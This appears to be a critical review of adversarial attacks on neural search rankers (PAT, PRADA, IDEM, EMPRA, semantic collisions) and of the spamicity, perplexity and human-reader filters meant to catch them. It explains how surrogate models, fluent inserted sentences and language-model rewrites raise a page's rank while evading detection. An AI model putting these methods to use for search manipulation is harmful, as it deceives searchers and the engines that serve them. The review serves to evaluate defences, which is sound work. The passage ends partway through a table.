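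Legitimate pages contain plenty of text that isn't in full sentences, such as headings, menus, opening hours and product specifications. People who write in a second language or post quickly on forums also make mistakes. In the tests, the filter flagged 26.2% of the original MS MARCO passages, which are mostly running prose, so the rate on whole web pages could well be higher. A strict acceptability filter would also demote honest but clumsy writers while passing professional spammers who have a good editor or a language model.

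### Classifiers trained on labelled spam

Unlike the filters above, which need someone to decide in advance what they should look for, a trained classifier learns this from examples. People label a set of pages as spam or honest, and a program adjusts its weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It then scores unlabelled pages.

*Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010) describes a simple filter. The filter reads up to the first 35,000 bytes of a page, including its technical headers, and records which sequences of four consecutive characters occur. *Passport*, for example, contains *pass*, *assp*, *sspo*, *spor* and *port*. Each sequence has a weight, and the page's score is the sum of the weights of the sequences present. The score estimates the logarithm of the odds that the page is spam,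 so 0 means even odds and 2.2 means a probability of about 90%.

All weights start at zero. For each training page, the program calculates the current probability of spam, $\hat{p}$, and then changes the weight $w$ of every sequence on the page:

$$w\leftarrow w+0.002\,(y-\hat{p})$$

Here $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for an honest page. If the filter gives an honest page a 90% probability of being spam, the weight of every sequence on that page falls by 0.0018. Sequences found mostly in spam end up with positive weights, and those found mostly on honest pages end up with negative ones.

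The filter records only whether a sequence is present, so the tenth *passport renewal* adds almost nothing to the score. It recognises spam by its typical vocabulary and page code. A single inserted sentence also barely changes the score unless it adds sequences with unusually large weights. A sentence of 100 characters contains about 100 four-character sequences, and many of those already occur elsewhere on the page.

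Newer classifiers replace the character sequences with a neural language model. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on pairs of original and manipulated passages. Such a model can use word order and context, so it can learn to spot traces that a list of character sequences would miss. But it learns only from the manipulations in its training set, and its accuracy often fell close to chance when the researchers tested it on an attack it hadn't seen.

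### Testing on the spam of the 2000s

In one early test, Ntoulas and colleagues took a random sample of 17,168 English-language pages from about 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search crawler had collected in August 2004. They inspected each page by hand and judged 2,364, or 13.8%, to be spam. The crawler already used some spam filters, so the true share on the web was probably higher.

They then measured features of each page's content, such as the number of words in the title, the average word length, and the share of text inside links. The most useful single feature was how much a page shrinks when a standard program compresses it, because repeated text compresses well. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. But few pages were that repetitive, and a classifier using compression alone found only 27.9% of the spam.

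Combining the features worked far better. The researchers used decision trees, which sort pages by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a page contains more than a certain share of the most common English words. They trained the trees on nine tenths of the sample, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every page had been tested. Their best combination of trees found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 non-spam pages, or 1.3%.

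Other groups could not easily compare their filters with these results until they had shared collections. The best known from this period is WEBSPAM-UK2006, a crawl of 77.9 million pages from .uk sites in May 2006. Volunteers classified a sample as normal, borderline or spam, and the average of their votes decided the label. The organisers added automatic votes of "normal" for sites in the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites, and for domains such as .ac.uk and .gov.uk. WEBSPAM-UK2007 was a second crawl, with labels for a few thousand more sites. According to Cormack and colleagues, these labels apply to whole sites. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a filter recognises a spam site, but not whether it can find a sentence planted on an honest one.

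Zhou and colleagues tested spamicity on 8,239 labelled items from the 2006 collection, 767 of them spam, after leaving out 176 borderline cases. They compared it with a decision tree they built using ten features in the style of Ntoulas and colleagues. The tree found 83.1% of the spam, and 82.0% of what it flagged was spam. The simple version of spamicity did worse than the tree, but the version with six signs did better. The comparison somewhat favours spamicity, because the researchers chose its best thresholds on the same pages they used to judge it but tested the tree on pages it had not seen. Leaving out the borderline cases also made the task easier for every filter.

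Cormack and colleagues worked on a much larger scale and also asked whether filtering improves search. ClueWeb09, a crawl from early 2009, contains about 500 million pages in English. When one of the research groups behind the study looked at the top ten results for 67 trial queries, it judged 81% of the sampled pages to be spam. The team trained three versions of its filter:

- One used labelled sites from WEBSPAM-UK2006.
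- Another needed no human judgement. The team took the 1,000 most popular searches of 2008, starting with "britney spears", and labelled the top ten results for each as spam on the assumption that spammers would target those searches. For honest examples it used 10,000 pages from the Open Directory.
- The last used 756 pages that people had judged in about two hours and 20 minutes.

Scoring all the English pages took one ordinary PC about 48 hours. The team then tested the filters on pages that a different group had judged. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen spam page gets a higher spam score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The filter trained on the UK sites reached 0.94, and a combination of all three reached 0.95. The UK filter's result is perhaps more surprising, because its training pages came from a different and much smaller crawl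 that was about three years older. Spam vocabulary evidently hadn't changed much in between.

Removing the spammiest 70% of pages improved the results of almost every system that had taken part in that year's TREC web search evaluation. The team's own simplest system had been the worst, with only 8% of its top ten results relevant on average. Filtering raised this to an estimated 44%, higher than the best system's score without a filter. Removing pages at random brought no comparable gain. One of the few systems that did slightly worse after filtering returned only Wikipedia pages, so there was no spam to remove from its results.

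These results are impressive for such a simple program, but they measure how well it detects junk in general. Cormack and colleagues deliberately ignored the author's intent and counted any page as spam if it was unlikely to be relevant to any query that might reasonably retrieve it. A useful page with one manipulative sentence is not spam by that definition. The other collections have a similar gap, because their labellers marked only the spam they recognised. Manipulated text that fooled them counted as honest, so a filter scored better for letting it through.

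The spammers in these collections also could not respond to the filters being tested. Gan and Suel, in *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure*, observe that spammers respond to each new defence with new techniques, and argue that trained classifiers can quickly adapt. That may be true for mass-produced spam, which supplies thousands of new training examples. It is less clear that classifiers can adapt quickly to manipulations people seldom notice, since someone must find and label examples before a classifier can learn from them.

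A filter's results on old spam can mislead even when an attacker isn't targeting that filter. Wu and colleagues ran the simple spamicity filter on documents stuffed with query words and on documents in which their own attack had replaced some words with synonyms. With a threshold of 0.08, the filter caught 81.0% of the stuffed documents but only 7.1% of those with synonyms. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 raised the figures to 99.4% and 19.2%. The comparison covers only manipulated documents, so it doesn't show how many unmanipulated ones the lower threshold would flag.

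## The experiment that made triggers fluent and consistent

Liu and colleagues designed the attack in *Order-Disorder*, Pairwise Anchor-based Triggers (PAT), with text filters like these in mind. PAT searches for a few words that raise a passage's rank, read naturally and suit the passage. They published their code and data, and later researchers trained detectors on PAT triggers and used the triggers to test defences, including RobustMask, a method for hardening rankers. Any faults in the original experiment also matter for this later work.

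### Semantic collisions

PAT grew out of an earlier attack. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) searched for "semantic collisions", texts that are unrelated to a query but that a model still rates as relevant to it. To keep the texts unrelated, they banned the query's own words (except very common ones such as *the*) and the 500 to 2,000 other words that the model rated closest to the query. A collision therefore can't work by keyword stuffing.

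One of their targets was Birch, a ranker that combines a BM25 score for a news article with BERT's scores for its sentences. In a white-box attack, they inserted collisions into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000 for each of 50 topics. They also measured how much real text a perplexity filter would have to flag to catch 90% of the collisions.

| Kind of collision | Articles reaching the top 10 | Articles reaching the top 100 | Real text flagged |
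|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 49.9% | 86.7% | 0.8% |
| Padded with common words | 20.6% | 69.7% | 29.3% |
| Written with a language model | 12.3% | 60.6% | 13.7% |

The unconstrained collisions were incoherent strings of words, which a perplexity filter can remove while wrongly removing almost no honest text. Song and colleagues made a padded kind by penalising improbable wording and filling part of each collision with very common words. These collisions were still nonsense, often ending in a run of *of of of* or *to to to*, but such repetition is easy for a language model to predict. A language model wrote the more natural collisions while the search steered it towards words that raised the relevance score. On news articles, these were easier to filter than the padded ones.

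Perplexity filtering did much worse on a dataset of chat replies. The filter would have had to throw out 93.8% of the real replies to catch 90% of the natural collisions.

An outsider could not have made these collisions directly, because the search requires access to the ranker's internals. Using a different model to make them would not have been reliable either, since none of the collisions built for BERT in a paraphrase test fooled RoBERTa. The search also didn't take the surrounding article into account, so even a fluent collision could be out of place. PAT was an attempt to solve both problems.

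### A surrogate trained on ranked lists

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only ranked lists and doesn't know the model or its training data. They attacked two public rerankers trained on MS MARCO, BERT-Large and MiniLM. MiniLM is smaller but ranks slightly better, with an MRR@10 of 39.7 on the MS MARCO development set against 37.1 for BERT-Large.

For each target, they collected its ranked lists for the development queries and turned every list into pairs. If one passage ranked above another for the same query, the surrogate had to learn to give it the higher score. Each query supplied roughly 400 pairs, mostly from the top 25 results, for a total of about 2.7 million. In simplified form, training reduces the following loss for each pair, where $s_i$ is the surrogate's score for the higher-ranked passage and $s_j$ its score for the lower-ranked one:

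$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the surrogate scores both passages equally, 0.13 if it scores the higher-ranked passage two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores that passage two points below. Training requires only the real ranker's ordering of the passages, not its scores or labels of true relevance, so the surrogate also learns the ranker's mistakes.

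Before this step, they trained the surrogate on Natural Questions, a public set of Google search questions with Wikipedia passages. The surrogate for MiniLM shared 77.0% of its top ten results with MiniLM on the TREC 2019 queries, and the surrogate for BERT-Large shared 71.3% with its target. Two copies of the same ranker trained from different random starting points shared 75.3%, so the surrogate matched MiniLM about as closely as a retrained copy would. Using some of the target's own training data instead of Natural Questions raised the overlaps only to 77.2% and 72.1%, so keeping the training data secret did little to protect the ranker in this setting.

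Triggers worked better when the team made them with a surrogate that imitated the target ranker. With MiniLM's surrogate, 10.2% of passages reached MiniLM's top 50, compared with 2.4% when the team used a similar BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO but not on MiniLM's rankings. Triggers made for a different ranker gave mixed results. Those made for MiniLM moved 19.4% of passages into BERT-Large's top 100, close to the 21.6% achieved with BERT-Large's own surrogate. Those made for BERT-Large moved 6.0% into MiniLM's top 100, compared with 15.2% for MiniLM's own surrogate.

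The numbers of pairs imply nearly 7,000 searches per target, each going well beyond the first page of results. An engine that enforces a ban on automated queries might notice this.

### Three goals in one score

PAT uses the surrogate to build a trigger one token at a time, keeping the most promising partial triggers as it goes. For a query $q$ and a passage $p$, it scores each candidate trigger $t$ by

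$$s(q,t)+\lambda_1\log P(t)+\lambda_2 N(p,t)$$

Here $s(q,t)$ is the surrogate's relevance score, $P(t)$ is the probability a language model gives to the trigger's wording, and $N(p,t)$ is another model's estimate of the probability that the trigger comes next after the passage. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of fluency and fit relative to rank.

The ranking term uses a "pairwise anchor", which is the text of the query's top three results joined together. The search favours words that help the trigger compete with the anchor in the surrogate's pairwise comparison. It also gives an initial advantage to words from the anchor and words that are similar to the query according to the surrogate. Because PAT favours such words, which Song and colleagues banned, its triggers may work partly by matching keywords.

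The language-model term counters perplexity filters, because raising $\log P(t)$ for a trigger of fixed length lowers its perplexity by definition. The term should also help against grammar checks, because probable word sequences are usually closer to correct English.

The next-sentence term is meant to stop a reader, or a filter that compares the trigger with its surroundings, from noticing that the trigger is off topic. It uses BERT's ability, learned in its original training, to predict whether one piece of text followed another or came from somewhere else. It is the only term in the formula that depends on which passage the trigger will join, since the ranking score covers only the query and the trigger.

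The formula does not penalise spamicity. If a PAT trigger evades a spamicity filter, it does so because it can raise the ranking score without repeating the whole query.

### What the disguise costs

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues took 100 queries from the TREC 2019 collection and, for each, the five passages that the target ranked lowest among its top 1,000. They added a six-word trigger to the front of each of the 500 passages and had the target rank it again. (Their printed example has only four words, so they were probably counting tokens.) They compared PAT with natural collisions and with the crudest method, pasting in the query itself. To see how much each constraint weakened the attack, they also ran PAT without the fluency term, without the next-sentence term, and without either.

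| Text inserted | BERT-Large: top 20 | BERT-Large: top 100 | BERT-Large: average gain | MiniLM: top 20 | MiniLM: top 100 | MiniLM: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The query | 74.0% | 91.2% | 950 places | 68.4% | 89.8% | 945 places |
| PAT, no constraints | 25.2% | 40.0% | 585 | 17.2% | 33.4% | 557 |
| PAT, fluency only | 15.0% | 32.2% | 515 | 11.0% | 29.4% | 569 |
| PAT, next-sentence only | 15.6% | 31.2% | 467 | 4.8% | 20.4% | 471 |
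| Full PAT | 7.2% | 21.6% | 417 | 4.6% | 15.2% | 373 |
| Natural collision | 3.6% | 8.2% | 298 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 154 |

Together, the constraints cut the share of passages that reach the top 100 roughly in half, from 40.0% to 21.6% on BERT-Large and from 33.4% to 15.2% on MiniLM. The share that reaches the top 20, where a searcher might see the passage, falls by more than two thirds.

On MiniLM, dropping the next-sentence term nearly doubles the share in the top 100, while dropping the fluency term adds only about five points. On BERT-Large, the two terms have about the same effect. For this kind of attacker, making a trigger fit the page therefore seems at least as hard as making it read well. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, as it suggests that a good check on fit would force attackers to accept much lower rankings.

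The paper's introduction makes the attack look stronger than these figures do. It reports that the triggers raised nearly 98% of passages from the bottom of the list and took nearly 40% into the top 100, but these numbers match PAT without its constraints. Full PAT, which disguises its triggers, raised 92% to 94% of passages and took 15% to 22% into the top 100, so the introduction's top-100 figure is roughly double the figure for disguised triggers. The discussion of the results also says that PAT moved 20.4% of passages into MiniLM's top 100, but that figure is for the version without the fluency term.

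A success rate above 90% means little for passages that start at the bottom of the list. The team also tested HotFlip, an older method that starts with repeated copies of the word *the* and replaces them one by one with better words. It raised 87.4% of passages on BERT-Large, but by an average of only 43 places, and just 0.2% reached the top 100.

PAT's lead over natural collisions is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from handicaps on the collisions rather than from a better way of searching. The team made the collisions with a separate ranker that didn't imitate either target. They also kept the core of the collision method unchanged, so it presumably still avoided words related to the query, while PAT sought them out.

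The MiniLM figures for pasting in the query also need some caution. They match the paper's figures for another ranker in every column, so one row may be a copying error. The BERT-Large figures do not have this problem and show the same large advantage for pasting in the query.

### Tests against filters and readers

Pasting in the query works much better than PAT, so the case for PAT depends on how much harder it is to detect. Liu and colleagues first ran a spamicity filter on a random sample of 50 triggers with their passages.

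| Spamicity threshold | Flagged with the query inserted | Flagged with a PAT trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 28% | 4% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 86% |

PAT is clearly much harder to catch at the two middle thresholds. The sample is small, so the true rate behind the 14% could be from about 7% to 26%, but chance can't explain the gap between 14% and 80%. PAT's advantage almost disappears at the strictest threshold, where the filter catches 43 of the 50 passages with PAT triggers and 49 of the 50 with the query.

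Whether a search engine could use that threshold depends on how many honest passages it would flag, which the study doesn't report for any of the four. Zhou and colleagues expected people to set the threshold according to how much spam they would tolerate, so there is no single correct setting. In tests by Chen and colleagues, their version of the filter flagged 28.5% of original MS MARCO passages at a threshold of 0.16. If the two versions are comparable, catching even 42% of PAT triggers would mean flagging more than a quarter of honest passages.

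The test Liu and colleagues describe may not be comparable to Zhou and Pei's system, which they cite. Zhou and Pei score a page against its own keywords, while Liu and colleagues' test takes a passage together with a query. If that test counted only the query's words, pasting in the query would raise the score almost by definition. A legitimate passage that answered a question in the searcher's own words would also look suspicious.

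They also write that adCenter, Microsoft's advertising service at the time, had validated the detector. Zhou and Pei mention only a research contract with adCenter, and add that their findings do not necessarily reflect their funders' views.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of real passages from the top and bottom of the rankings, PAT triggers, and triggers made without the constraints. The unconstrained triggers were clearly separated from real text by this measure. PAT triggers still had higher perplexity than real passages overall, but the two distributions overlapped a good deal. The team concluded that a strict threshold would flag too much honest text and a loose one would miss too many triggers.

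The conclusion is plausible, but they set no threshold and report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Song and colleagues had set a threshold and reported both rates two years earlier, so a direct comparison would have been possible.

This test was in one respect harder on PAT than a real filter that scores whole passages would be, because GPT-2 scored the triggers without surrounding text to dilute their perplexity. Comparing a six-token fragment with a full passage also isn't quite fair, because a language model has little context for predicting the first few words of any text.

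The grammar test used two online checkers, Chegg Writing and Grammarly, although the paper mentions three. In passages without any insertion, Chegg Writing found 39 issues and Grammarly found 77. The counts rose to 59 and 98 with PAT triggers, and to 71 and 132 with the query inserted instead. Natural collisions produced fewer issues than PAT triggers, at 52 and 88.

The paper calls these counts averages, but a short passage could hardly contain 77 mistakes, so they are probably totals for a sample. If the sample was again 50 passages, the untouched passages averaged about one issue each, and PAT triggers added about two issues for every five passages. It would then be very hard to tell passages with triggers from untouched ones by counting errors.

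Three doctoral students in information science, all experienced annotators, labelled 50 passages for each method as normal or visibly altered. They also rated the fluency of the trigger alone from 1 to 5.

| Text inserted | Share marked normal | Fluency of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The query | 10% | 4.78 |
| PAT, no constraints | 12% | 2.68 |
| PAT, fluency only | 14% | 3.62 |
| PAT, next-sentence only | 14% | 3.18 |
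| Full PAT | 70% | 4.35 |

The query was the most fluent text in the test, but readers still spotted it nine times out of ten because it had nothing to do with the passage. PAT with only one of its two constraints did hardly better than PAT with neither, while using both raised the share marked normal to 70%. This is the study's best evidence that a trigger has to be both fluent and consistent to escape notice.

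The 70% lacks a baseline, however, because the readers did not rate any original passages. In the similar test by Wu and colleagues, the figure for original documents was 88%. If these three readers judged text similarly, PAT triggers looked noticeably more suspicious than original text, though far less so than the alternatives. But the two tests used different texts and readers, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

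The test may also exaggerate how much a pasted query stands out. Many web pages use a question as a heading, so a query placed above a passage that answers it might look normal. The pasted queries stood out here because every passage came from the bottom of the ranking and was almost certainly irrelevant to the query.

### Whether the disguise pays

A spammer wants passages that reach a high rank and stay there. Multiplying the share of passages that reach the top 100 by the share that the spamicity filter misses gives a rough comparison of the methods. This assumes that the filter is no more likely to catch the triggers that gain the most rank than other triggers, and it relies on a small sample of 50.

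| Spamicity threshold | BERT-Large: query | BERT-Large: PAT | MiniLM: query | MiniLM: PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65.7% | 20.7% | 64.7% | 14.6% |
| 0.20 | 18.2% | 18.6% | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| 0.15 | 7.3% | 12.5% | 7.2% | 8.8% |
| 0.10 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

When the filter is lenient, pasting in the query works much better than PAT for reaching the top 100, even though it is easier to detect. PAT matches it on BERT-Large at a threshold of 0.20 and does slightly better on MiniLM at 0.15. For reaching the top 20, pasting in the query works better at every threshold on both rankers. Against this one filter, then, PAT's less detectable text is an advantage only when the filter is strict, and the advantage is small.

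The calculation omits the penalty for getting caught, which probably matters more. It counts a flagged passage only as wasted effort, but Google can penalise a whole site. At a threshold of 0.20, a spammer who pastes queries into 50 pages of one site would have about 40 of them flagged, compared with seven for PAT. If a human reviewer also looked at the pages, the students' ratings suggest that nine in ten pasted queries would stand out, compared with three in ten PAT triggers. PAT therefore suits someone with a valuable site better than someone who can abandon the site.

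Liu and colleagues argue that pasting in the query will also lose its effect on commercial engines, whose rankers learn from large logs of real searches. That may be right, but they didn't test it, and they didn't test PAT on a live engine either. They write that ranking models like those of Google and Amazon are vulnerable, but their evidence comes from two public rerankers.

### What a next-sentence score measures

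The paper gives one worked example. The query is "what type of eruption does pavolf have", probably a misspelling of Pavlof, a volcano in Alaska. The passage is about the cost of the French and Indian War and how it led to the Stamp Act. MiniLM ranked the passage 998th, and it was probably a candidate only because it mentions the war's "eruption into a worldwide conflict".

| Version of PAT | Trigger placed before the passage | New rank |
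|---|---|---|
| No constraints | this type known protovolf | 14 |
| Next-sentence only | type known as torvolf | 6 |
| Fluency only | this type occurs two convolf | 123 |
| Full PAT | is known as torvolf | 65 |

All four triggers contain an invented word ending in *volf*, like the misspelt name *pavolf* in the query. BERT-style models break unfamiliar words into pieces, so the invented words probably share one or more pieces with *pavolf*. If so, the triggers work partly by stuffing the text with fragments of a keyword.

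An invented word may even help a trigger get past the spamicity filter. In the original formula, a single very rare word can sharply lower a page's score, and an invented word is as rare as possible. The study doesn't include a count of triggers with invented words, so this effect may explain little of PAT's advantage.

The example Liu and colleagues offer doesn't seem to show that PAT triggers look more natural and suit the passage better than triggers made without the constraints. With the trigger in place, the passage opens with "is known as torvolf", a fragment that has no subject and refers to something that doesn't exist. The next sentence is about events between 1754 and 1763. Anyone who read the passage with any care would see that the words don't belong.

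Part of the explanation may be that PAT adds the next-sentence score to the scores for rank and fluency, without requiring a minimum fit. A trigger that fits the passage badly can therefore still be chosen if it does well enough on the other two. The paper doesn't give the next-sentence score for this trigger, so readers can't tell whether the model rated it a good fit or the other two scores outweighed a bad one.

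Another problem is that the score estimates whether the trigger could follow the passage, but the main experiment puts the trigger before it. The team also tested other positions on MiniLM. Full PAT moved 17.2% of passages into the top 100 with the trigger at the end, the only position that matches the score, compared with 15.2% at the front and 9.6% in the middle. But this test measured only rank, and no one asked readers whether a trigger at the end was harder to notice.

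A deeper problem is that next-sentence prediction is easy. BERT learned it by distinguishing real continuations from text taken from elsewhere, which a model can often do by checking whether the two pieces share a topic. A phrase with almost no content, such as "is known as", has no clear topic, so a topic check is unlikely to reject it. A high score may therefore mean only that the model detected no obvious clash. For a reader, consistent text should also say something true, or at least sensible, about the page's subject.

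The readers' ratings are still meaningful, since triggers made with both constraints fooled them far more often. But the source of the passages may have helped the triggers go unnoticed. MS MARCO passages are extracts from web pages, and many are untidy. The one in the example repeats itself almost word for word and is missing the first letter of a sentence, so it reads "he costs of the French Indian War". Readers could mistake a stray fragment at the start of such a text for another copying fault, but on a complete, edited page they would probably see it as an error that someone should fix.

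## Later attack experiments, from single words to whole documents

PAT made triggers harder to notice, but much less effective at raising a page's rank. Later attacks change pages in other ways, and some seem to avoid most of that loss.

*PRADA* (Wu and colleagues) replaced words with synonyms. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), from the group that ran the filter tests described earlier, introduced IDEM, in which a language model writes a sentence that links the page to the query. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) rewrote a page's own sentences to be closer in meaning to the query or the top result, and inserted the new text. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked for one change that would raise a page for a whole group of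 related queries. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) combined changes to words, phrases and sentences.

| Study | Change to the page | Ranker | What the attacker sees | Filter test | Rank gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 50 words replaced by synonyms | BERT | Ranked lists, and the page's rank after each change | Spamicity: 19.2% flagged at 0.05 | 96.7% of documents rise at all |
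| Chen and colleagues | One added sentence of up to 12 words | MiniLM | Ranked lists | Perplexity, with no threshold | Top ten: 87.4% from ranks 51–100, 54.3% from the bottom of 1,000 |
| Bigdeli and colleagues | Added text based on the page's own sentences | MiniLM | Ranked lists | Perplexity, with no threshold | Top ten: 95.6% from ranks 51–100, 64.9% from the bottom of 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, topic-oriented | A five-word trigger | BERT | Ranked lists | Spamicity: 6.4% flagged at 0.08 | Top ten: 6.5% from average ranks of 95–100 |
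| Liu and colleagues, multi-granular | Up to 25 words, in pieces of any size | DeBERTa, trained on ChatGPT's rankings | Ranked lists | Spamicity: 6.2% flagged at 0.08 | Top ten: 85.8% from ranks 30–60, 34.3% from the bottom of 100 |

The starting ranks, text lengths and thresholds differ, so the rows don't show which attack is best.

### Synonyms and single words

PRADA uses a surrogate model to find the words that most affect a page's score. For each word, it calculates how the word's representation inside the model would have to change to raise the score, and picks the synonym closest to that target. It then checks the page's new position in the real ranking and keeps the synonym only if the page has risen.

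That check seems to matter more than the calculation. When Wu and colleagues used random changes instead of calculated ones, the success rate on documents fell only from 96.7% to 94.7%. When they replaced all the important words without the synonym rule or the check, it fell to 39.6%. On a live engine, each check would require publishing the edit and waiting for the engine to crawl and rank the page again. Testing dozens of words this way could take a long time, and an engine that compares versions of a page might detect the pattern.

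The high success rate also does not show how little some pages gain. In the one example Wu and colleagues print, a document rises from 60th to 35th. Chen and colleagues later ran PRADA on short passages against MiniLM. Passages ranked 51 to 100 gained 23 places on average, and 3.5% reached the top ten. Only one of 5,000 passages from the bottom of the lists reached the top ten.

PRADA evades the spamicity filter because it doesn't repeat the query, but its synonyms often damage the grammar. In the paper's example, "constitutional monarchy" becomes "constitution monarchy" and "like canada" becomes "like canadian". In the test on passages ranked 51 to 100, PRADA raised average perplexity from 37.3 to 94.4, more than twice the threshold of 44 used in the earlier filter tests. Many passages may have lower perplexity than this average, but a perplexity filter would probably still catch far more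 of PRADA's output than a spamicity filter does.

Readers notice the damage more in short texts. Wu and colleagues used a collection whose documents average 1,129 words, and their judges marked 85% of PRADA's documents and 88% of the originals as unaltered. Chen and colleagues used MS MARCO passages, which average only 58 words, and their judges, two per passage, marked 45% of PRADA's passages and 69% of the originals as normal. Short passages contain fewer words with a good synonym, and each bad synonym stands out more.

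The one-word edits by Karmakar and colleagues would hardly change the perplexity or spamicity of a whole page. They also raise a page's rank only modestly, and that limit probably protects search engines better than any filter on the page's text.

### Sentences that link a page to a query

IDEM gets much larger gains from a whole sentence. It uses BART, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to write many candidate sentences that could stand between the query and the passage. BART isn't told to raise the passage's rank. A surrogate ranker comes in only afterwards, to help choose a sentence and a place for it. Each combination gets the score

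$$\alpha\times\text{coherence}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{relevance}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much coherence counts. The coherence score comes from BERT's next-sentence prediction, the same doubtful measure that PAT uses, though IDEM checks the joins on both sides of a sentence in the middle of a passage. Chen and colleagues gave coherence much less weight for passages at the bottom of the ranking, so there the disguise depends mostly on BART's ability to write a sentence that fits.

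For each of 1,000 queries, the researchers tested five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and the five lowest-ranked passages. The table gives the share of passages that reached MiniLM's top ten and the average perplexity.

| Text inserted | Top ten, from ranks 51–100 | Perplexity | Top ten, from the bottom | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.3 | – | 50.5 |
| The query | 86.9% | 45.4 | 47.8% | 67.5 |
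| PAT trigger | 30.6% | 50.9 | 6.2% | 71.4 |
| IDEM sentence | 87.4% | 36.4 | 54.3% | 54.9 |

IDEM does at least as well as pasting in the query, and it slightly lowers the perplexity of the higher-ranked passages, so no perplexity threshold could reliably separate them from the originals. In this test, IDEM shows almost none of the trade-off between rank and fluency that limited PAT.

IDEM also needs much less information about the ranker than PAT does. The results above come from a surrogate trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries. With rankings for only 200 queries, IDEM still moved 74.8% of the higher-ranked passages into the top ten, while PAT's share fell to 8.5%. With a surrogate trained on Natural Questions and no rankings from MiniLM, the figures were 65.3% and 2.7%. That surrogate was hardly better than BM25 at ranking MS MARCO passages and shared only 27% of its top ten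 with MiniLM. A strictly enforced ban on automated queries would have badly weakened PAT but would protect much less against IDEM.

The likely reason is that success depends mostly on the sentence itself. BART is given the query, so its sentences tend to contain the query's words and something that resembles an answer. Almost any ranker can recognise such a sentence as relevant, and the surrogate only has to pick a good one. Having more candidates to choose from helps. When the maximum was cut from 500 to 100, the shares reaching the top ten fell to 77.9% and 41.4%.

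The evidence that readers can't spot the sentences is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that IDEM scored highest with readers, who marked 78% of its passages as normal, but this was the version with 100 candidates. The version with 500, which gives the best attack results, scored 64%. Readers marked only 69% of untouched passages as normal, and there were just 32 passages per method, so small differences mean little. The two readers of each passage also agreed barely more often than chance on the version that scored 78%. The researchers take this as a sign of how well the sentences blend in, but the readers could equally have been guessing.

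The position of the inserted sentence may help a defender. With the best surrogate, IDEM placed about 84% of its sentences at the very start of the passage, where rankers of this type tend to give words more weight. Checking how well a page's opening fits the rest would therefore cover most of them. This check would be less useful against an attacker using the surrogate trained on Natural Questions, with which IDEM placed only 10% to 22% of sentences at the start.

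### Text modelled on the top result

EMPRA works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It takes a sentence from the page and moves its embedding towards that of an anchor, which can be the query, the top-ranked passage or the most similar sentence in that passage. A limit on each move is meant to keep some of the original meaning. Another model then turns the new embedding back into words, and EMPRA chooses where to insert them in much the same way as IDEM.

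Bigdeli and colleagues stress that EMPRA doesn't depend on a surrogate, but their main results of 95.6% and 64.9% come from a version that used one to choose the text and its position. That surrogate had learned from MiniLM's rankings for all 6,837 queries. They also tried four surrogates that had learned nothing from MiniLM. With these, 74.3% to 85.2% of the higher-ranked passages and 35.1% to 47.6% of the lowest reached the top ten. These effects are still large, and they better indicate what an outside attacker could achieve.

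They also tested the inserted text on two rankers that the surrogate hadn't been trained to imitate, one based on the language model ELECTRA and the other on DistilRoBERTa. About 90% of the higher-ranked passages reached the top ten on both, compared with 26% to 29% for PAT. The attack may carry over because all these rankers share a weakness from being trained on MS MARCO, or because the text contains ordinary signs of relevance that any competent ranker would score highly. A sentence modelled on the top result needn't depend on the quirks of a particular network, as a trigger such as *torvolf* probably does.

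EMPRA also lowers average perplexity, from 37.3 to 34.4 for the higher-ranked passages and from 50.5 to 47.1 for the lowest. It outperforms the older attacks on MiniLM, but this comparison does not independently confirm their results, because the figures for PRADA, PAT and IDEM match those from Chen and colleagues in every column the two papers share. The matching figures almost certainly come from the same texts or the same runs.

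Bigdeli and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite whole passages to rank higher for a query while keeping their content and structure. Without guidance from a ranker, GPT-4 moved 65.0% of the higher-ranked passages and 28.7% of the lowest-ranked into the top ten. These rates are well below the best results for IDEM and EMPRA, but the method requires almost no skill and no training or surrogate model.

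Documents rewritten by GPT-4 had an average perplexity of 49.0, close to the 50.9 for PAT, although GPT-4 writes far better English. The rewrites also scored as harder to read than the originals on a standard readability formula. A perplexity filter might therefore flag a well-written rewrite while passing a plain sentence from IDEM that adds little.

### What each filter still detects

The older attacks first find words that raise a document's score, then try to make them less strange. PAT penalizes odd wording and PRADA uses only synonyms, but both leave traces. IDEM instead has a language model write normal sentences, then chooses among them to raise the document's rank. A fluency filter, which is designed to catch broken text, therefore has little to detect.

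Fluent text can still contain too many query words. In their multi-granular study, Liu and colleagues ran several attacks against the same ranker and tested the resulting text with a spamicity filter, GPT-2 and five human readers.

| Attack | Average perplexity | Flagged at spamicity 0.08 | Flagged at spamicity 0.02 | Marked normal by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
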